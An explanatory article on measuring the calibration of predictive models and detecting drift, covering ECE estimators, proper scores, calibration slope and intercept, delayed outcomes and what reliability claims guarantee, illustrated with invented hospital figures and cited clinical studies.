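# Calibration metrics and drift detection as evidence that a predictive model is reliable

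## What do calibration, drift and reliability mean for a model learned from data?

A predictive model learned from data takes the recorded features of a case and returns the probability of some event, for instance that a patient admitted today will die within thirty days. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes they know, and users then apply it to new ones. Calibration is how closely the model's probabilities match how often the event happens. Drift is a change over time in the cases or in how they turn out, and it can make a model that was well calibrated in testing less so in use. Reliability is broader and means that the model keeps doing what its users need, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Organisations that deploy models offer measurements of calibration and drift as evidence of reliability.

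### Calibration and discrimination

Write f for the model, X for the features of a case and Y for its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all cases given probability v, the event happens in a fraction v of them. If ten cases each receive 0.7 and the event happens in seven, the model is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Calibration applies to groups because a single case ends in 0 or 1, so any probability in between misses it, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event. One may give tomorrow a 60% chance of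 rain and the other 30%, because they sort days into different groups. A model can also be calibrated on average over a population but not within every part of it. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated for patients in general but wrong for a small group with a particular medical history.

Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well a model ranks events above non-events, regardless of the size of its probabilities. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with the event than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

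Invented figures for one hospital show that calibration and discrimination are separate properties. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die. Model A assigns every patient a 10% risk of death. It is calibrated, because 10% of them die, but it is useless for telling patients apart, with an AUC of 0.5. Model B assigns 5% to 800 patients, of whom 40 die, and 30% to the other 200, of whom 60 die. It is also calibrated, and its AUC is 0.72. Model C halves every probability from model B. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.72, but model C predicts 50 deaths where 100 occur. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its outputs by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a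 woman at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data on two million British patients. Choosing by AUC would have favoured NICE Framingham, which scored 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would have led to overtreatment. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

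### Proper scores

A proper score is a penalty for probability forecasts that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. Not every plausible penalty has this property. Take the plain absolute gap and let q be 0.3: an honest forecaster pays 0.42 on average, and one who always states 0 pays 0.30.

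*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) writes the average of a proper score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the average score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Discrimination is the improvement in score that the model gains by separating cases, and it is a different number from the AUC. For the three hospital models, uncertainty is 0.090 and the other values are as follows.

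| Model | Probabilities | Predicted deaths (100 occur) | AUC | Miscalibration | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 5% or 30% | 100 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| C | 2.5% or 15% | 50 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.085 |

Model C has a better Brier score than model A even though it misses half the deaths, so a better Brier score does not prove that a model is well calibrated. The score also depends on how common the event is. Predicting the base rate for every patient gives a score of 0.09 where one patient in ten dies and 0.25 where half do.

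The opposite mistake, looking at calibration alone, can do more harm. Recalibration means adjusting a model's probabilities after training without changing the model. Resin re-examined a published experiment that had compared recalibration methods for image classifiers using only a calibration metric. The method that scored best replaced each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, one image category at a time, and did not rescale the results to sum to one. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, averaged over seven classifiers, it cut the miscalibration term to a seventh but more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. On a harder set with a hundred categories, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Another method, which fits a smooth rising curve to the outcomes and then rescales the results, improved calibration on both sets and lost almost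 no accuracy.

### Calibration intercept and slope

The miscalibration term gives the size of an error and not its direction. Two numbers from a logistic regression supply the direction. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An analyst regresses the outcomes on the model's log-odds,

logit Pr(Y = 1) = α + β · logit(f(X)),

and reads off the calibration intercept α, ideally 0, and the calibration slope β, ideally 1.

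Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to half the cases and 90% to the other half, which are log-odds of −2.20 and +2.20. If the event happens in 25% of the first group and 75% of the second, the true log-odds are −1.10 and +1.10. The regression then gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, because the general level is right but the predictions are twice as extreme, in log-odds, as they should be. If the event instead happens in 5.3% and 81.8% of cases, the true odds are half the predicted odds in both groups, so each predicted log-odds is 0.69 too high. The slope is then 1, because the spread is right, and the intercept is −0.69. A slope above 1 would mean that the predictions are not extreme enough.

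Published intercepts follow two conventions. Van Calster and colleagues fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, so that it measures the level alone, whereas *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates both together. For model C, the first convention gives about 0.8 and the second about 1.0. Both fit a straight line, so a model whose probabilities are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends can still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. Analysts therefore also draw a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability.

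### Kinds of drift

Model B can go wrong over time in several ways. The hospital's patients and their outcomes follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which factors into P(X), the mix of patients, and P(Y | X), the risk of a patient with given features.

Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the risk given the features does not. Suppose the hospital opens a geriatric ward, and half the patients now fall into the 30% group instead of a fifth. Deaths rise from 100 to 175 per 1,000, and model B correctly predicts 175. This depends on each probability being right for every kind of patient who receives it. Suppose instead that the 5% group contains equal numbers of younger patients at 2% and older ones at 8%. If older patients come to make up three quarters of the group, 6.5% of it will die. The model still predicts 5%, so it is no longer calibrated, even though no patient's own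 risk has changed. Moreo (2025) stresses in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is relative to one distribution.

Researchers define a change in the outcome rate in two ways. In label shift, as Moreo defines it, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. For example, an epidemic raises the death rate among patients from 10% to 20%, but those who die have the same features as those who died before. Every patient's odds then rise by a factor of 2.25, by Bayes' theorem, so a true risk of 5% becomes 10.6% and one of 30% becomes 49.1%. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the mix of patients fixed and raises the constant in the risk equation. Both versions move every patient's true log-odds by the same amount,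 so the calibration slope of model B stays at 1 and only its intercept changes.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation of features to outcome. Strictly, this includes the two cases just described, but drift is harder to correct when it changes the risk for some patients and not others. If a new drug halves deaths in the 30% group and does nothing for the 5% group, the calibration slope of model B falls to 0.58, and no uniform correction to the level of its predictions will fix it. Definitions can change as well as biology. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 afterwards.

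Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, used the calibration intercept and slope to distinguish drift in level from drift in structure. They divided 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020 into five successive periods, then repeatedly fitted a model on the earlier periods and tested it on the next. The model still ranked patients by risk on unseen periods, with an average AUC of 0.77, and the slopes ranged from 0.99 to 1.19, which suggests that the weights of the predictors were more or less stable. The level had drifted by the last period, when the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die and 40.5% did. Some of this may reflect which hospitals took part, since the number of contributing units fell from 29 to 15.

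The right remedy depends on the kind of drift. In the simulations of Elayan and colleagues, re-estimating only the intercept worked poorly when the association between predictors and outcome had shifted, and re-estimating the intercept and slope together gave more variable calibration. In practice, the cause of a problem is seldom clear at first, and a surge of alerts does not by itself prove that a model is miscalibrated. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts of a widely used sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names a changed mix of patients as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources.

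### Late and missing outcomes

All these checks need outcomes, which can arrive late or never. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate labels, delayed labels and labels that never arrive. The hospital has to wait thirty days to learn a thirty-day death rate. A bank learns of a default months after it grants a loan, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Other outcomes can't be observed because people acted on the model's prediction. If doctors treat a high-risk patient and the patient lives, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

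Delayed outcomes do less harm than selectively observed ones. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the estimate is only out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of which outcomes arrive depends on the model or on the outcome itself, and is biased otherwise. For example, the hospital records a death on the day it happens but can confirm survival only on day thirty, so on day ten every case with a known outcome is a death. Even when the delay doesn't bias the estimate, it leaves what *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls a blind period, in which drift can begin and grow unnoticed.

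### Tests and alarms

Chance alone produces gaps between prediction and outcome, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding when a gap counts. The rule starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model is calibrated. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients a month, and the hospital raises an alarm if 20 or fewer die or if 40 or more die. If the model is calibrated, the false-alarm rate is about 4% of months. The power of the test is the probability of an alarm when the model is miscalibrated. If the true risk has risen to 40%, the power is about 54%, so the test misses the change in nearly half of all months. When power is this low, the absence of an alarm is poor evidence of calibration. Lane notes that a test on a very large sample, by contrast, will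 inevitably reject the null hypothesis, because no real model is exactly calibrated.

Someone who repeats the test every month needs two more quantities. The average run length is the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed, here about 27 months. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm, here about two months on average once the true risk is 40%. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the hospital sets the alarm to go off only at 45 or more deaths, or at 15 or fewer, a false alarm comes about once in 56 years, and the average delay grows to nearly six months.

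### What a reliability claim contains

NIST, the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. Saying only that "this model is reliable" omits most of these details. A checkable claim must state the quantity it concerns, the population and period it covers, the tolerance and the level of confidence.

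For example, a reliability claim about the ADNEX model could concern the ratio of observed to predicted cancers among 894 women with an ovarian tumour, recruited from 2015 to 2019. In the ADNEX study, Van Calster and colleagues found a ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). The people who will use the model have to set the tolerance. If they accept a ratio within 10% of 1, the claim fails because the whole interval lies above 1.10. The same model looked excellent at ranking the same women, with an AUC of 0.91.

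A model's calibration depends on the population as much as on the quantity it predicts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new setting ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

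Three claims about calibration are easily confused, and they differ in the period they cover. The first is that a model was calibrated when tested. This concerns a finished sample, and a large enough sample can settle it. The second is that the model has stayed calibrated, which requires outcomes gathered since the test. If the model predicts a thirty-day outcome, complete evidence is always a month old. The third is that the model will stay calibrated, which is a forecast about patients, treatments and record-keeping. Past measurements support it only if there is also some reason to expect that these will not change much. Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study "only a snapshot". They add that good results from tens of hospitals would still not guarantee good results at the next hospital, or as populations change.

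## How is calibration error computed, and why does the number depend on the method?

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the probability a model states and the true frequency of the event among the cases that receive that probability:

ECE = E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 means that the predicted probabilities differ from the actual frequencies by five percentage points on average. Nobody can compute this directly, because most models give nearly every case a different probability. If only one patient receives 0.3127, the data contain only one outcome at that value, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Every method therefore uses outcomes from cases with similar probabilities, and the methods differ in which cases count as similar.

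### From predictions to binned ECE

Most analysts group cases into bins by predicted probability. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the practice to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. The table below groups 200 invented patients into five bins.

| Bin | Patients | Mean probability | Predicted events | Observed events | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
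| 0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.08 | 8 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 12 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The reliability diagram plots observed frequency against mean probability for each bin. The first two points lie above the diagonal and the other three below it, so the model's probabilities are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. Lane recommends placing each point at its bin's mean probability rather than at the bin's centre. The first bin's centre is 0.10, which equals its observed frequency, so a point drawn there would lie on the diagonal and hide the gap.

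Binned ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin b:

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|,

where n is the total number of cases, ȳ_b is the observed frequency in the bin and p̄_b the mean probability. Here it is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.06. Put another way, the predictions miss by 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2 events in the five bins, which makes 12 in 200.

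Some researchers average the squared gaps instead, or take the square root of that average. For the same table, these methods give 0.0065 and 0.080 respectively. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use "calibration error" for the square-root version and ECE for the average of absolute gaps, but usage varies, so readers can't tell from the name alone which number a paper reports.

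### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The bins in the table have equal width. Half the patients fall into the first bin and only ten into the last, so the last bin's observed frequency of 0.70 is based on very few people. Many image classifiers fill equal-width bins even less evenly, because nearly all their confidence values are close to 1. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted smooth curves to the outputs and accuracy of ten such classifiers and used the curves to generate artificial data whose calibration error they knew. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width for every bin-based estimator they tried.

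Equal-count bins lose detail where cases are sparse. With 40 patients per bin, the top bin in the invented example would stretch from about 0.5 to 1 and hide the large gap among the ten patients at highest risk.

Bin boundaries matter most when a model uses only a few distinct confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines the confidence, from 0 to 100, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated for its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most values were 90, 95 or 100, and moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the estimated ECE by about 13% of its value. With so few distinct values, the analyst can give each one its own bin, which removes the need to choose boundaries.

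### Noise and cancellation

Binned ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance and the formula counts every deviation as a gap. For example, suppose a calibrated model whose probabilities are all near 0.5 is tested on 1,000 cases in 15 equal-count bins. Each bin holds about 67 cases, so its observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.25/67) ≈ 0.061. The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives a binned ECE of about 0.05. With 10,000 cases, each bin holds about 667, the standard deviation is 0.019, and the binned ECE is about 0.015. For such a model, the binned ECE with B bins and n cases is about 0.4 × √(B/n), so lowering it to 0.005 with 15 bins would take about 95,000 cases.

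Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derive the exact bias of the squared calibration error for a calibrated model whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With B equal-width bins and n cases, the bias is almost exactly B/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0025, whose square root is again 0.05.

By the same arithmetic, a perfectly calibrated model with the probabilities and bins in the invented table would have an average calibration error of about 0.045, so most of the table's 0.06 could be noise.

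Binning can also make the error look too small, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. If we merge the second and third bins of the table, the two missing events in one offset two of the three surplus events in the other, and binned ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.04. With a single bin it falls to 0.02. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any fixed set of bins and any continuous one-to-one model, there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that the coarse bins had hidden some of the error, but noise also raises the estimate as the number of bins grows, so the increase alone does not prove this.

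No choice of bins avoids both problems. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), once the bins are fine enough to resolve the miscalibration, the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bins, so quadrupling the bins halves it. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that, if the true frequency varies smoothly with the stated probability, the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the sample size. With that number of bins, halving the bound on the estimation error takes eight times as many cases.

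Without an assumption of this kind, no estimator works for every model. Suppose all of a model's outputs lie close to 0.5 but no two are the same. In one scenario, every outcome is a coin toss and the model is calibrated. In another, the exact digits of the output determine the outcome, and the outputs that lead to 1 are finely interleaved with those that lead to 0, so the average squared gap is 0.25. A sample with no repeated output looks the same in both scenarios, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.125 on average in one of them. Chatterjee and Barber give a general theorem with this bound, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

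### Debiasing, smoothing and neighbouring pairs

The squared version of binned error has a simple correction. On average, the squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency, and the analyst can estimate that variance from the same bin and subtract it:

debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · [(ȳ_b − p̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)].

In the invented table, this correction reduces the estimate from 0.0065 to 0.0011. The method comes from two meteorological papers published in 2012. Kumar and colleagues later proved that the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The correction cannot recover errors that cancelled inside a bin, and it has no exact counterpart for the absolute gap.

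Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their "sweep" estimator increases the number of equal-count bins one at a time and stops just before the observed frequencies fail to rise from each bin to the next. It assumes that events become more frequent as the predicted probability rises. In their simulations, which used the square-root version of the error, the sweep had the lowest bias for realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, while the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated ones. When they used each estimator to pick a recalibration method for the ten classifiers, the sweep agreed with their best estimate of the truth in seven cases, while ordinary binning agreed in three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

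Kernel smoothing measures calibration error without bins. At each point t on the probability scale, Błasiok and Nakkiran take a weighted average of the residuals y − f(x), with weights that follow a bell curve and shrink as f(x) moves away from t. They average the absolute value of the resulting curve over the range of predictions. The width of the bell curve, called the bandwidth, has the same role as bin width. Increasing the bandwidth always lowers the measured error, so exactly one bandwidth equals the error it produces, and they use that one. On one illustrative data set, 15 bins gave 0.161 and smoothing gave 0.138 ± 0.016. ECE can jump when the model's outputs change by a tiny amount, and smoothing also removes this discontinuity. The smoothed error is a different quantity from ECE, though the two are often close. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE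 with a smoothed measure of their own on pre-trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close.

Chatterjee and Barber's estimator needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. They sort the cases by stated probability, multiply each residual (outcome minus stated probability) by the next one, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring residuals are independent and the products average to zero. Where the model's probabilities are too high, neighbouring residuals are both negative on average, so their products tend to be positive. A single estimate can be too high by chance, but the estimator's expected value never exceeds the true squared error and is only slightly below it unless the calibration curve oscillates rapidly. When four language models scored product reviews for sentiment, the estimator came closer than binning to a reference value computed from 50,000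 reviews.

The neighbour method, however, has a larger random error. For a calibrated model with probabilities near 0.5 and 1,000 cases, its formula implies a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with about 0.0014 for the debiased estimator with 15 bins. The square of a constant gap of 0.05 is only 0.0025, so the neighbour method would need about 40,000 cases for that value to be two standard deviations above zero.

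### Calibration and refinement

A different approach starts from proper scores. Write C for E[Y | f(X)], the true frequency given the model's output. The average Brier score then splits into two parts:

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. Refinement corresponds to uncertainty minus discrimination in Resin's three-part split. Every proper score splits this way, but the measures of distance in the first part and uncertainty in the second depend on the score.

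The hospital's model C has a Brier score of 0.085, made up of 0.005 calibration error and 0.080 refinement. Doubling its outputs turns it back into model B and removes the calibration error. Relabelling the outputs cannot lower the refinement, because that would take better information about the patients.

Refinement is worth reporting alongside calibration in comparisons of recalibration methods. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed reliability diagrams alone made it hard to compare two common methods, one that replaces probabilities with bin frequencies and one that fits a rising curve. The trade-off between them became clear only in diagrams that also showed sharpness, which is closely related to refinement.

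### V-ECE: calibration error as excess loss

The example of model C suggests a way to measure calibration error: recalibrate the model as well as possible and see how much its score improves. With ℓ for the proper score and g for a function that maps each output to a new probability,

calibration error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − min_g E[ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)].

The best g returns the true frequency. With the Brier score, this gives the squared gap between prediction and frequency, but Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no fixed proper score gives the absolute gap. They instead let the score depend on the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, a case contributes Y − f(X) if g raises its probability and f(X) − Y if g lowers it, and the estimate is the average of these contributions. For model C, the best g raises every probability, so the estimate is the shortfall in predicted deaths, (100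 − 50)/1,000 = 0.05, which is the model's exact ECE.

In practice the analyst has to learn g from data. V-ECE does this by cross-validation:

1. Divide the test cases at random into five parts.
2. Fit g on four of them. The default method first divides all log-odds by one fitted number, known as temperature scaling, and then corrects what remains with small decision trees.
3. Compute the contributions on the fifth part, whose outcomes played no role in fitting g.
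4. Repeat for each part, average the results, and replace a negative total with zero.

Step 3 prevents the upward bias of binning. Binned ECE uses the same outcomes to determine whether a bin's probabilities are too high or too low and to measure by how much, so noise always adds to the total. In V-ECE, a g that has only fitted noise is as likely to be wrong as right about the direction of the error on new cases, and its mistakes lower the estimate. No g can do better on average than the best one, so the estimate is, in expectation, a lower bound on the calibration error. A single estimate can still be too high by chance. Replacing negative totals with zero also weakens the guarantee, by at most about one standard deviation of the estimate.

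No estimator of the absolute gap is unbiased. If a model always outputs 0.5 for an event whose true frequency is θ, its ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of anything computed from n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, but |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so no estimator's expected value can equal it for every θ. The debiased formula avoids this problem because it estimates the squared error, (θ − 0.5)², which is a polynomial.

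To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues needed realistic classifiers with a known calibration error. They took the predictions of 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers on tabular data and fitted a separate model to the relation between those predictions and the real outcomes. They treated this fitted relation as the truth and drew new outcomes from it. They compared 17 estimators for binary outcomes and 5 for multiclass ones, including V-ECE.

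V-ECE estimated all three multiclass errors most accurately. The only earlier multiclass method in the test, a kernel estimator, overestimated the error on nearly every data set. The binary results were closer. For the absolute gap, a version of V-ECE with a three-parameter recalibration curve was slightly more accurate than the default. For the squared error, the paper's main text reports that V-ECE was significantly more accurate than the debiased estimator, but a table in its appendix shows the debiased estimator doing slightly better, by a non-significant margin, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

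The estimates were usually low, as the theory predicts. The median estimate was 84% of the true value for the binary absolute gap and less than half for squared errors. The absolute gap is easier to estimate because g only has to fall on the correct side of the stated probability, while the squared error requires g to match the true frequency. Because the estimates tend to be low, a low V-ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration than a high V-ECE is of bad calibration.

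Smoothed ECE and a method based on fitting a rising curve were better than V-ECE at ranking eight binary classifiers by absolute calibration error, with rank correlations between 0.7 and 0.8 against 0.6 to 0.7 for V-ECE. An upward bias that all the models share does not change their order. The benchmark is limited because many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, and because the known truth is itself the output of a fitted model.

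### More than two outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, a model returns a list of probabilities that sum to one, and "calibrated" can mean three things. Top-class calibration means that the class with the highest probability is correct as often as that probability predicts. Per-class calibration means that the probabilities for each class, taken separately, match how often that class occurs. Full multiclass calibration means that the whole list matches the true frequencies among cases that receive that list.

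Top-class calibration is the most common definition in published work and the weakest. Suppose a model gives every patient a 60% chance of a benign tumour, 30% of an infection and 10% of cancer, and the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. Its top-class error is zero, although it understates the risk of cancer by a factor of three. The choice of definition can also change which of two methods has the lower error. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling had a lower top-class error than a more flexible method but a higher per-class error.

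Per-class calibration has a gap of its own, which an invented example with four equal groups of patients and three conditions makes visible.

| Group | Stated probabilities | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |

Groups 1 and 2 both receive a predicted probability of 0.2 for the first condition, which occurs at a frequency of 0.2 across the two groups. The same match holds for every other condition and predicted value, so the predictions are calibrated for each condition separately. But in three of the four groups, the full list of predicted probabilities does not match the observed frequencies. The full error, which sums the absolute gaps over the three conditions, averages 0.15.

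Full calibration is hard to measure with bins because the number of bins needed to cover all possible lists grows rapidly with the number of classes. V-ECE avoids this by fitting g to the whole list. The scale also depends on whether the analyst adds the gaps over classes or averages them. With two classes, adding them gives twice the binary ECE. With 1,000 classes, the average of the per-class ECEs cannot exceed 0.002, however bad the model, because the gaps for any one case add up to at most 2.

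### What a report must state

Calibration figures can be compared only if each report states the type of gap (absolute, squared or square root), the probabilities covered (one event, the top class or all classes), and the estimator with its settings. The settings are the number and type of bins for binning, and the recalibration method and number of folds for V-ECE. Each report should also describe the test population, give the number of cases, and confirm that none were used to train or recalibrate the model. It should include a proper score as well, because a method can improve calibration by discarding information.

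The figure also needs a measure of uncertainty. Lane describes bootstrapping, in which the analyst repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement and recomputes the metric each time. This shows the spread of the estimate but does not remove its bias. To account for the bias, the analyst can keep the model's probabilities, repeatedly draw new outcomes at random according to them, and recompute the metric each time. The average of these results is the score to expect from a perfectly calibrated model on a test of that size. For the invented table, the analyst could report "binned ECE 0.060 (absolute gap, five equal-width bins, 200 patients), against about 0.045 for a perfectly calibrated model with the same probabilities".

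Without knowing the ECE expected from noise alone, a reader can easily rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose one model has a binned ECE of 0.05 on 1,000 cases and another has 0.03 on 10,000, both with 15 equal-count bins and probabilities near 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.05 on average with 1,000 cases, but only 0.015 with 10,000. The second model's ECE is twice what noise would produce, so that model is almost certainly miscalibrated.

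## What does a low calibration error guarantee to someone who acts on the predictions?

Most people who receive a probability have to turn it into a yes-or-no decision. Gopalan and Hu use the example of carrying an umbrella. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for being without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 0.1. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, someone who applies this rule to the stated probability does at least as well as they would with any other rule based on the forecast alone. The same is true of every decision, whatever the losses, and only perfectly calibrated forecasts have this property.

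Real models are never exactly calibrated, so users need to know how much a given calibration error can cost them.

### The cost of trusting a miscalibrated model

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe a decision by one number, τ. Acting unnecessarily causes a loss of τ and missing an event causes a loss of 1 − τ, so the user should act when the probability of the event is at least τ. Suppose the model states a probability p above τ, but the true frequency c is below τ. The average loss is τ(1 − c) from acting and (1 − τ)c from not acting, so acting on the prediction adds an average loss of τ − c. This is at most p − c, the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so the average extra loss from trusting the model cannot exceed its ECE.

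Model C, the hospital model that halves every risk, has an ECE of 0.05. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 20%. Model C predicts a 15% risk for 200 patients whose true risk is 30%, so they go untreated. The loss is 0.10 for each of them, or 0.02 averaged over all 1,000 patients. If the threshold were 10%, these 200 patients would be treated and the miscalibration would cause no loss.

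Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the largest loss that miscalibration can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

With an ECE of 0.05, the worst-case loss can be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.10. A model that always states 0.50 when the true probability is 0.55 is near the top of this range, because a user with a threshold just above 0.50 makes the wrong decision in every case. A model whose predictions are spread evenly over the scale and are all 0.05 too high is near the bottom, because only the cases with predictions just above the user's threshold, about 5% of the total, lead to a wrong decision, and most of those are close calls.

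### Why ECE jumps

If an event never happens in half of all cases and always happens in the other half, a model that predicts 0.5 for every case is calibrated and has an ECE of 0. Lowering the prediction by a tiny amount e in the first half and raising it by e in the second changes the ECE to 0.5 − e, because each prediction now identifies the kind of case and the true frequencies at the two predictions are 0 and 1.

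Binned ECE behaves just as strangely in this example. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that, with equal-width bins, binned ECE is about 0 if the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even, because an even number puts a bin boundary at 0.5, between the two predictions.

The change did not make anyone's decisions worse. A user with a threshold of 0.5 now gets every case right, and a user with a threshold of 0.8 still never acts. ECE rises because it reflects how far users fall short of the best possible use of the model's outputs, and the outputs now contain information not captured by the stated probabilities.

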